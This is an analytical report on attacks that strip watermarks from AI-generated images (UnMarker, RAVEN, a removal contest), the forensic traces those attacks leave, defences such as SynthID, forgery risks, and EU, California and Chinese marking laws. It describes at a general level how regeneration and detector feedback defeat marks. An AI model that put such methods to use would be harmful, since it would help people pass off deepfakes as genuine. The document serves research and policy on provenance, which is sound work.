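
### UnMarker and RAVEN

UnMarker is a general attack that alters the image directly to disrupt whatever might be carrying a watermark. It requires no knowledge of the scheme and no access to a detector, but it is slow. MBZUAI's *The watermark that wasn’t there* (2026) puts the time at roughly five minutes per image and reports visible flaws in the results.

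RAVEN, which researchers from MBZUAI and Michigan State University presented at the CVPR 2026 computer vision conference, uses a diffusion model to redraw the scene as if the camera had moved slightly, while keeping the original's colours and textures. This takes about six seconds. The method builds on the weakness that the contest exposed in Tree-Ring. Most watermark detectors look for a pattern in particular places, and changing the viewpoint changes what is in those places.

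The researchers tested 15 schemes, including Tree-Ring, Stable Signature, Gaussian Shading and StegaStamp. The average detection rate for watermarks built in during generation fell from nearly 100% to about 2%. When the watermark was a bit string added to a finished image, decoders got about half the bits right, as they would by guessing. MBZUAI, which is reporting its own researchers' work, also says that RAVEN preserved image quality better than nearly every other attack tested.

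RAVEN needs no detector, no examples of the watermark and no knowledge of the scheme, whereas the contest's black-box entrants sorted the images and checked their progress on a leaderboard. RAVEN also works on both kinds of watermark that a double scheme would combine. If a single attack removes each kind almost every time, combining them adds little protection.

### What removal leaves behind

The contest counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the watermark and the picture still looked good. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) add a third requirement, which they call forensic stealth. The removal must not leave a recognisable trace of its own, because someone who removes a watermark usually wants the picture to pass as ordinary.

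They tested six attacks, including UnMarker and several kinds of regeneration. For each attack, they trained a detector to distinguish attacked images from ordinary ones, and gave both sets the same file format and light editing so that the detector could not rely on differences in either. Every detector caught at least 99% of the attacked images at a target false positive rate of 1%. A single detector for all six attacks caught 97.6%.

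They also checked individual pictures against all three requirements:

$$J = \mathbf{1}\left[\text{watermark undetected}\;\wedge\; d \le \tau\;\wedge\;\text{no removal trace detected}\right]$$

Here *d* is the change from the watermarked image, *τ* is the largest acceptable change, and *J* is 1 only if the same picture meets all three conditions. Only 1 of 750 outputs from five attacks met all three.

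Checking each image separately matters because averages can hide whether an attack removed the watermark and preserved quality in the same image. An attack might remove the watermark from half the images but ruin them, and leave the other half intact and still marked. Its average removal and quality would both look moderate, although it had not succeeded on any image. The contest's scores have the same limitation because *A* and *Q* are separate summaries of the whole set. The winners removed the watermark from 95.7% of black-box images, but the share in which they also preserved good quality may be lower.

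An attacker can adapt to a forensic detector too. In one test, small pixel changes brought 99.97% of the outputs below a detector's decision threshold, but a newly trained detector then separated them perfectly from ordinary images. Goonatilake and Ateniese also prove that, under idealised assumptions, an attack could leave no trace, but it would have to keep the picture's content and replace the remaining detail with exactly the kind of variation that unmarked images have.

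These traces may be less useful in practice than the detection rates suggest. Each detector learned from labelled examples of one known attack, and the results do not show that it would recognise a new one. RAVEN was not among the six attacks. A 1% false positive rate is also ten times the contest's limit. *RemTraceNet* (2026) studies 23 removal methods in a more realistic situation, where the defender has only 10 to 200 attacked images for training.

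A trace is also weaker evidence than a watermark. It suggests that someone used a removal tool, but it does not identify the company whose generator made the picture. Someone could run a genuine photograph through the same tool to make it look suspicious.

### Recent defences

One response to the contest is to make watermarks that outsiders cannot recognise. Goonatilake and Ateniese describe a scheme based on pseudorandom codes, in which no efficient test can distinguish marked images from unmarked ones without the secret key, so entrants could not have sorted such images by their spectra. But the scheme does not prevent removal. The earlier theoretical paper *Watermarks in the Sand* proves that an attacker who can make small edits and judge image quality can wear down even a strong watermark while keeping the picture good.

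Google runs the largest watermarking system whose details are public. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system has marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Like StegaStamp, it marks finished images, so Google can use it with any generator.

The paper's experiments cover SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it was more robust to a wide range of common edits than the other schemes tested, and human raters found less visible damage. Gowal and colleagues relied heavily on human judgement because they consider automatic quality measures unreliable. The results are good for ordinary use but provide little evidence of how SynthID-O would withstand a determined attacker, because the contest's watermarks also coped with many ordinary edits.

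The Google researchers accept that "perfect security is impossible" and aim to make important attacks difficult and expensive. Their measures include limiting how often people can query the detector, and in October 2025 Google offered its verification service to trusted testers. Such restrictions would take away the feedback that helped the contest's entrants, but they would not hinder RAVEN, which needs no detector. MBZUAI reports no result for RAVEN against SynthID, however.

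## What the results mean for laws and standards on marking AI images

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. Tech Brew reported that one was to help people recognise AI-made content, for example with watermarks. That commitment had no deadline and no penalty for ignoring it. The European Union, California and China have since adopted binding rules, which differ widely in how difficult marks must be to remove.

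### The rules as of December 2026

Under Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide systems for generating images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as AI-made. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The law also allows for differences between types of content, for cost and for the generally acknowledged state of the art.

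The duty began on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The European Commission first proposed a deadline of 2 February 2027 for these systems, according to the law firm CMS's guide *Digital omnibus on AI*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

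The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out steps by which a company can show that it complies with Article 50(2). By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for AI providers, according to a list kept by the European Commission (2026). They include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Trufo, the contest's prize partner. Adobe, Midjourney and Stability AI are not on the list. Companies that have not signed must still comply with Article 50(2), but they have to show this in another way.

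California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. Providers must offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in each image, naming the company, the system and the time of creation. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed the start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, it also requires large online platforms to show users the provenance data in files and bars them from knowingly stripping it.

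China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a hidden label in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the picture, and a visible label on content that could mislead the public. They encourage watermarks but don't require them, and they set no standard for how durable a watermark must be. They forbid people to maliciously delete, alter or forge labels, or to supply tools for doing so.

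### What "technically feasible" covers

In its guidelines of July 2026, the European Commission (2026) defines robustness as covering "both common alterations and adversarial attacks". A company therefore cannot comply just by showing that its watermark survives compression and cropping. Under the guidelines, a method is feasible if companies could implement it with currently available technology, whatever a particular company's resources. But companies do not have to use a method that is not yet on the market. "State of the art" means accepted good practice, which may exclude the latest research.

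The contest's top teams removed most of the watermarks, and the winners needed little computing power to defeat StegaStamp, so it would be hard to call those watermarks extraordinarily difficult to remove. But if no available watermark resists such attacks, a company that uses the best one has probably done all that the EU or California requires. A company may wait to adopt a defence until it has become good practice, even though attackers can use a new method on the day researchers publish it.

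The clause still has some force, because if one available watermark survives attacks much better than another, a company that chooses the weaker one needs a reason, such as cost. Regulators would need removal rates for each watermark to make that comparison, but the contest's organisers have published only overall results.

The code by Bontcheva and colleagues treats ordinary edits and attacks differently. Signatories must ensure that their marks are robust to ordinary processing, including rotation, mirroring, screenshots, and printing and scanning. For "copying, removal, regeneration, and modification attacks", they must ensure that robustness is assessed. A general commitment to maintain performance as far as feasible covers both, but the code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate.

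The code's measure of resistance to attack is also poorly suited to removal. Signatories are to measure whether their tools can verify a mark's integrity, meaning whether someone has tampered with it to misrepresent where the content came from. This works for a forged or altered mark, but after a successful removal the detector has no mark to check.

The exemption in Article 50(2) may leave another gap, because an ordinary image-cleaning tool could remove another company's watermark without having to add its own. The article exempts AI tools that do not substantially alter the user's input, and the Commission's examples include noise removal that leaves the meaning unchanged. Regeneration attacks also remove noise while trying to keep the content the same. Signatories may not market tools whose purpose is to circumvent marks, but that is not the purpose of a general image cleaner. Signatories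 must also try to preserve metadata on images that users feed into their systems, but this commitment does not cover watermarks.

### Three uses of a watermark

How much these gaps matter depends on what the watermark is for. The simplest use is to label images from people who aren't trying to hide that they used AI. Someone makes an illustration, perhaps crops it, and posts it, and the platform detects the watermark and adds a label. For this use, the watermark only has to survive ordinary handling, which the contest's watermarks did fairly well.

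Watermarks can also restore lost provenance records. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has a standard for attaching to an image file a signed record of the picture's authorship and edits. The signature reveals tampering, but a screenshot or a careless upload can discard the whole record. A watermark can carry a short identifier that leads back to a stored copy of the record. The scheme must be able to encode many different messages, so StegaStamp's 100 bits are more useful for this purpose than Tree-Ring's small set of distinguishable keys.

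The third use is to catch people who deliberately hide a picture's origin, such as someone passing off an AI-generated image of a politician as a photograph. The contest is mainly relevant to this use, because its entrants tried to remove watermarks as such a person would. Its removal rates have little bearing on the other two uses, where nobody is trying to remove the mark.

A watermark could also identify the user who made a picture, but the Commission's guidelines largely rule that out under Article 50(2). Marking should show how content was made, without processing information about its creator.

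### How much a detector's result reveals

Suppose a fraction *π* of all images are AI-made, the detector misses a fraction *m* of them, and it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of real images. Then

$$P(\text{AI}\mid\text{mark}) = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)f}$$

$$P(\text{AI}\mid\text{no mark}) = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 images, half are AI-made, and all of those are watermarked. Attackers try to remove the marks from a tenth of the AI images and succeed 96% of the time, roughly the winners' rate. That leaves 4,520 AI images with marks and 480 without. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector also flags 5 of the 5,000 real images. Of the 4,525 images with a detected mark, 99.9% are AI-made. Of the 5,475 images with no detected mark, 480 are AI-made, or about 9%.

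| Illustrative case | Chance of AI if marked | Chance of AI if unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of AI images attacked | 99.9% | 9% |
| Every AI image attacked | 98% | 49% |
| A tenth attacked, but half of AI images never had a watermark | 99.8% | 35% |
| A tenth attacked, and forgers mark a tenth of real images | 90% | 10% |
| Every AI image attacked, and forgers mark a tenth of real images | 28% | 52% |

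*Calculated from the formulas above, assuming that the detector catches every watermark nobody has attacked and that every forgery works.*

If every AI image is attacked, an unmarked picture is almost as likely to be AI-made as one picked at random. This case is more relevant to a suspicious political image, because people who want to deceive are much more likely to remove a watermark than people making birthday cards. A platform's average of 9% would be falsely reassuring about such an image.

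A missing watermark is also weak evidence that an image is real if many generators do not add one. In the third case, the extra AI images come from generators without watermarks, so making watermarks more robust would not help find them. Someone planning a deepfake can use one of these generators instead of attacking a watermark.

The reliability of a detected mark also depends on the share of images that are AI-made. If only 1% of a platform's images were AI-made, and a tenth of those had been attacked, about 90% of the images flagged by the detector would be AI-made. Out of a million images, it would correctly flag 9,040 and wrongly flag 990 real ones, so even a low false positive rate can put many photographers under suspicion.

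### Forgery

Saberi and colleagues had already shown that watermarks can be forged, but the contest did not test forgery. As Tech Brew reported, a forger could add a company's watermark to a real obscene picture, making it look like the product of that company's generator and damaging the company's reputation. A forger could also watermark a genuine photograph of a crime so that people dismiss it as AI-made.

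Soheil Feizi, one of the researchers behind that work, told Tech Brew that an unreliable watermark provides "zero information". In the example, a missing mark provides almost none once every AI image is attacked. A detected mark would provide none at all if forgers also marked about 3.9% of real images, because detectors would then flag real and AI images equally often. With more forgery than that, a mark would be evidence that an image is real. These conditions are extreme, though. Without forgery, a detected mark remains strong evidence that an image is AI-generated, even when attackers remove 96% of the marks.

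Forgery is the main danger when a watermark certifies official material. In a panel covered by *Highlights from the First ICLR 2025 Watermarking Workshop*, Wan-Sie Lee of Singapore's AI Safety Institute described the use of watermarks in the country's election safeguards. A forged mark could make people believe a fake election notice, which is worse than the doubt that might arise if someone removed the mark from a genuine one. A high removal rate in the contest is not evidence that a watermark can be forged.

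A signed metadata record is harder to forge than a watermark, because an outsider cannot produce the company's signature without its private key. But platforms and users strip metadata so often that a watermark without a matching record is not suspicious in itself.

### Whether watermarking is worth the effort

John Collomosse, who works at Adobe and on C2PA, argued at the same workshop that watermarking is one tool among many. He said that most manipulated content is not misinformation, and that most misinformation involves no technical manipulation. Often it is a real picture with a false caption. Even a perfect AI watermark would not help with that, but a record of when and where the picture originated might. On this view, watermarks are useful for reconnecting pictures with their records, and people should claim less for them because they fail against determined attackers.

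Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, the University of Waterloo researchers who made UnMarker, are much more negative. Their tool reduced even the best detection rate to 43%, and they concluded that watermarking "is not a viable defense against deepfakes", as quoted in Malwarebytes' *AI-generated image watermarks can be easily removed, say researchers* (2025). They reason that any watermark must leave the picture looking good and survive cropping, which limits where it can be placed, and that an attacker can disrupt those places without knowing the scheme. With deepfakes, someone also has a motive to do so.

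Kassis and Hengartner have the better argument about deliberate deception, and RAVEN's later results strengthen it. Their conclusion does not apply to the uses Collomosse discusses, where most people leave the mark alone. Even for deepfakes, a mark is useful for catching lazy or ignorant deceivers, as long as nobody treats a missing mark as proof that a picture is real.

The contest's organisers take a third position. Furong Huang told TRAILS that they wanted to "unearth" the weaknesses of watermarks, and the contest's full title describes it as a stress test. The best argument for this is that designers cannot fix a weakness they do not know about, and it is better that researchers find it than forgers or propagandists. The contest did identify specific problems, such as Tree-Ring's sensitivity to small shifts. It is less clear that finding them leads to a watermark that survives the next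 attack, because RAVEN exploited a broader version of the same problem in 2026.

MBZUAI, writing about RAVEN, argues that the gap between policy and technology is wider than policy documents suggest. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a watermark as a reliable test of origin, but it is less fair to the EU's code, published nine days later, whose drafters accept that in most cases no single marking technique is enough.

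### Testing, secrecy and layers

Neither the EU code's section for providers nor the Commission's guidance on marking mentions the contest, and MBZUAI bases its policy argument on RAVEN. Huang's recommendation of double watermarking does come from the contest. The arguments for requiring adversarial tests and against relying on secret methods are inferences from the contest's results.

At present, signatories must test their marks before release and regularly afterwards. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they can use their own. Inviting independent experts to attack the marks is optional. The contest is a good argument for making it compulsory, because entrants designed the most successful attacks after studying the images, and a company that picks its own attacks could easily miss them. The contest attracted 298 teams with $7,000 in prizes, so outside testing need not be expensive.

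Requiring companies to publish detection rates under named attacks would be more useful and easier to justify than setting a fixed passing score. If the score were strict, every watermark might fail, and if it were lenient, a company could advertise its pass as proof of security until someone published a better attack. Companies would also have to state the false positive rate and how much each attack damaged each image. The tests should use images the attackers have not tuned their methods on, and should include attempts to forge watermarks.

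Mauro Barni, a watermarking researcher at the University of Siena, advised the ICLR workshop to treat watermarking as a security problem and pay attention to the secrecy of keys. Hiding the watermarking method protects less than keeping the keys secret. The contest's black-box entrants removed watermarks without being told the method, and a secret method is harder for outsiders to test.

The contest's leaderboard scored only whole sets of images, but even those scores helped the entrants. The EU code requires companies whose images reach the public to offer a free public detector, which an attacker could use to check whether a particular picture still carries its watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage limits on how often people can query the detector, and require security measures where open access could endanger the watermark. Journalists, researchers and some other groups get unlimited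 free access, so the protection depends partly on checking that users who claim this access belong to those groups.

Another part of the code could help attackers identify the watermark. Signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, and one permitted way is to put a public signpost in each image showing which detector to use. This signpost would be similar to the labels that the beige-box entrants received. Companies can instead choose a method that puts no label in the image, such as a shared detection service.

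The code addresses the weakness of any single mark mainly by requiring two layers, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. This protects well against accidental loss, since a screenshot that discards the metadata may leave the watermark intact. It does little to stop someone who wants to hide an image's origin, because stripping metadata takes no skill and leaves only one watermark to remove, as in the contest. Huang's double watermarking would add a second watermark, which the code allows but does not require.

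Fingerprinting might help more. The company stores a compact description of each image it generates and compares suspicious pictures with the collection. Because the description comes from the visible content, it may still match after an attacker removes the watermark, provided the picture looks the same. Signatories can add fingerprinting but cannot rely on it alone, and the code's drafters point to its costs and privacy risks. The contest did not test fingerprinting, and RAVEN's change of viewpoint might defeat some fingerprints too.
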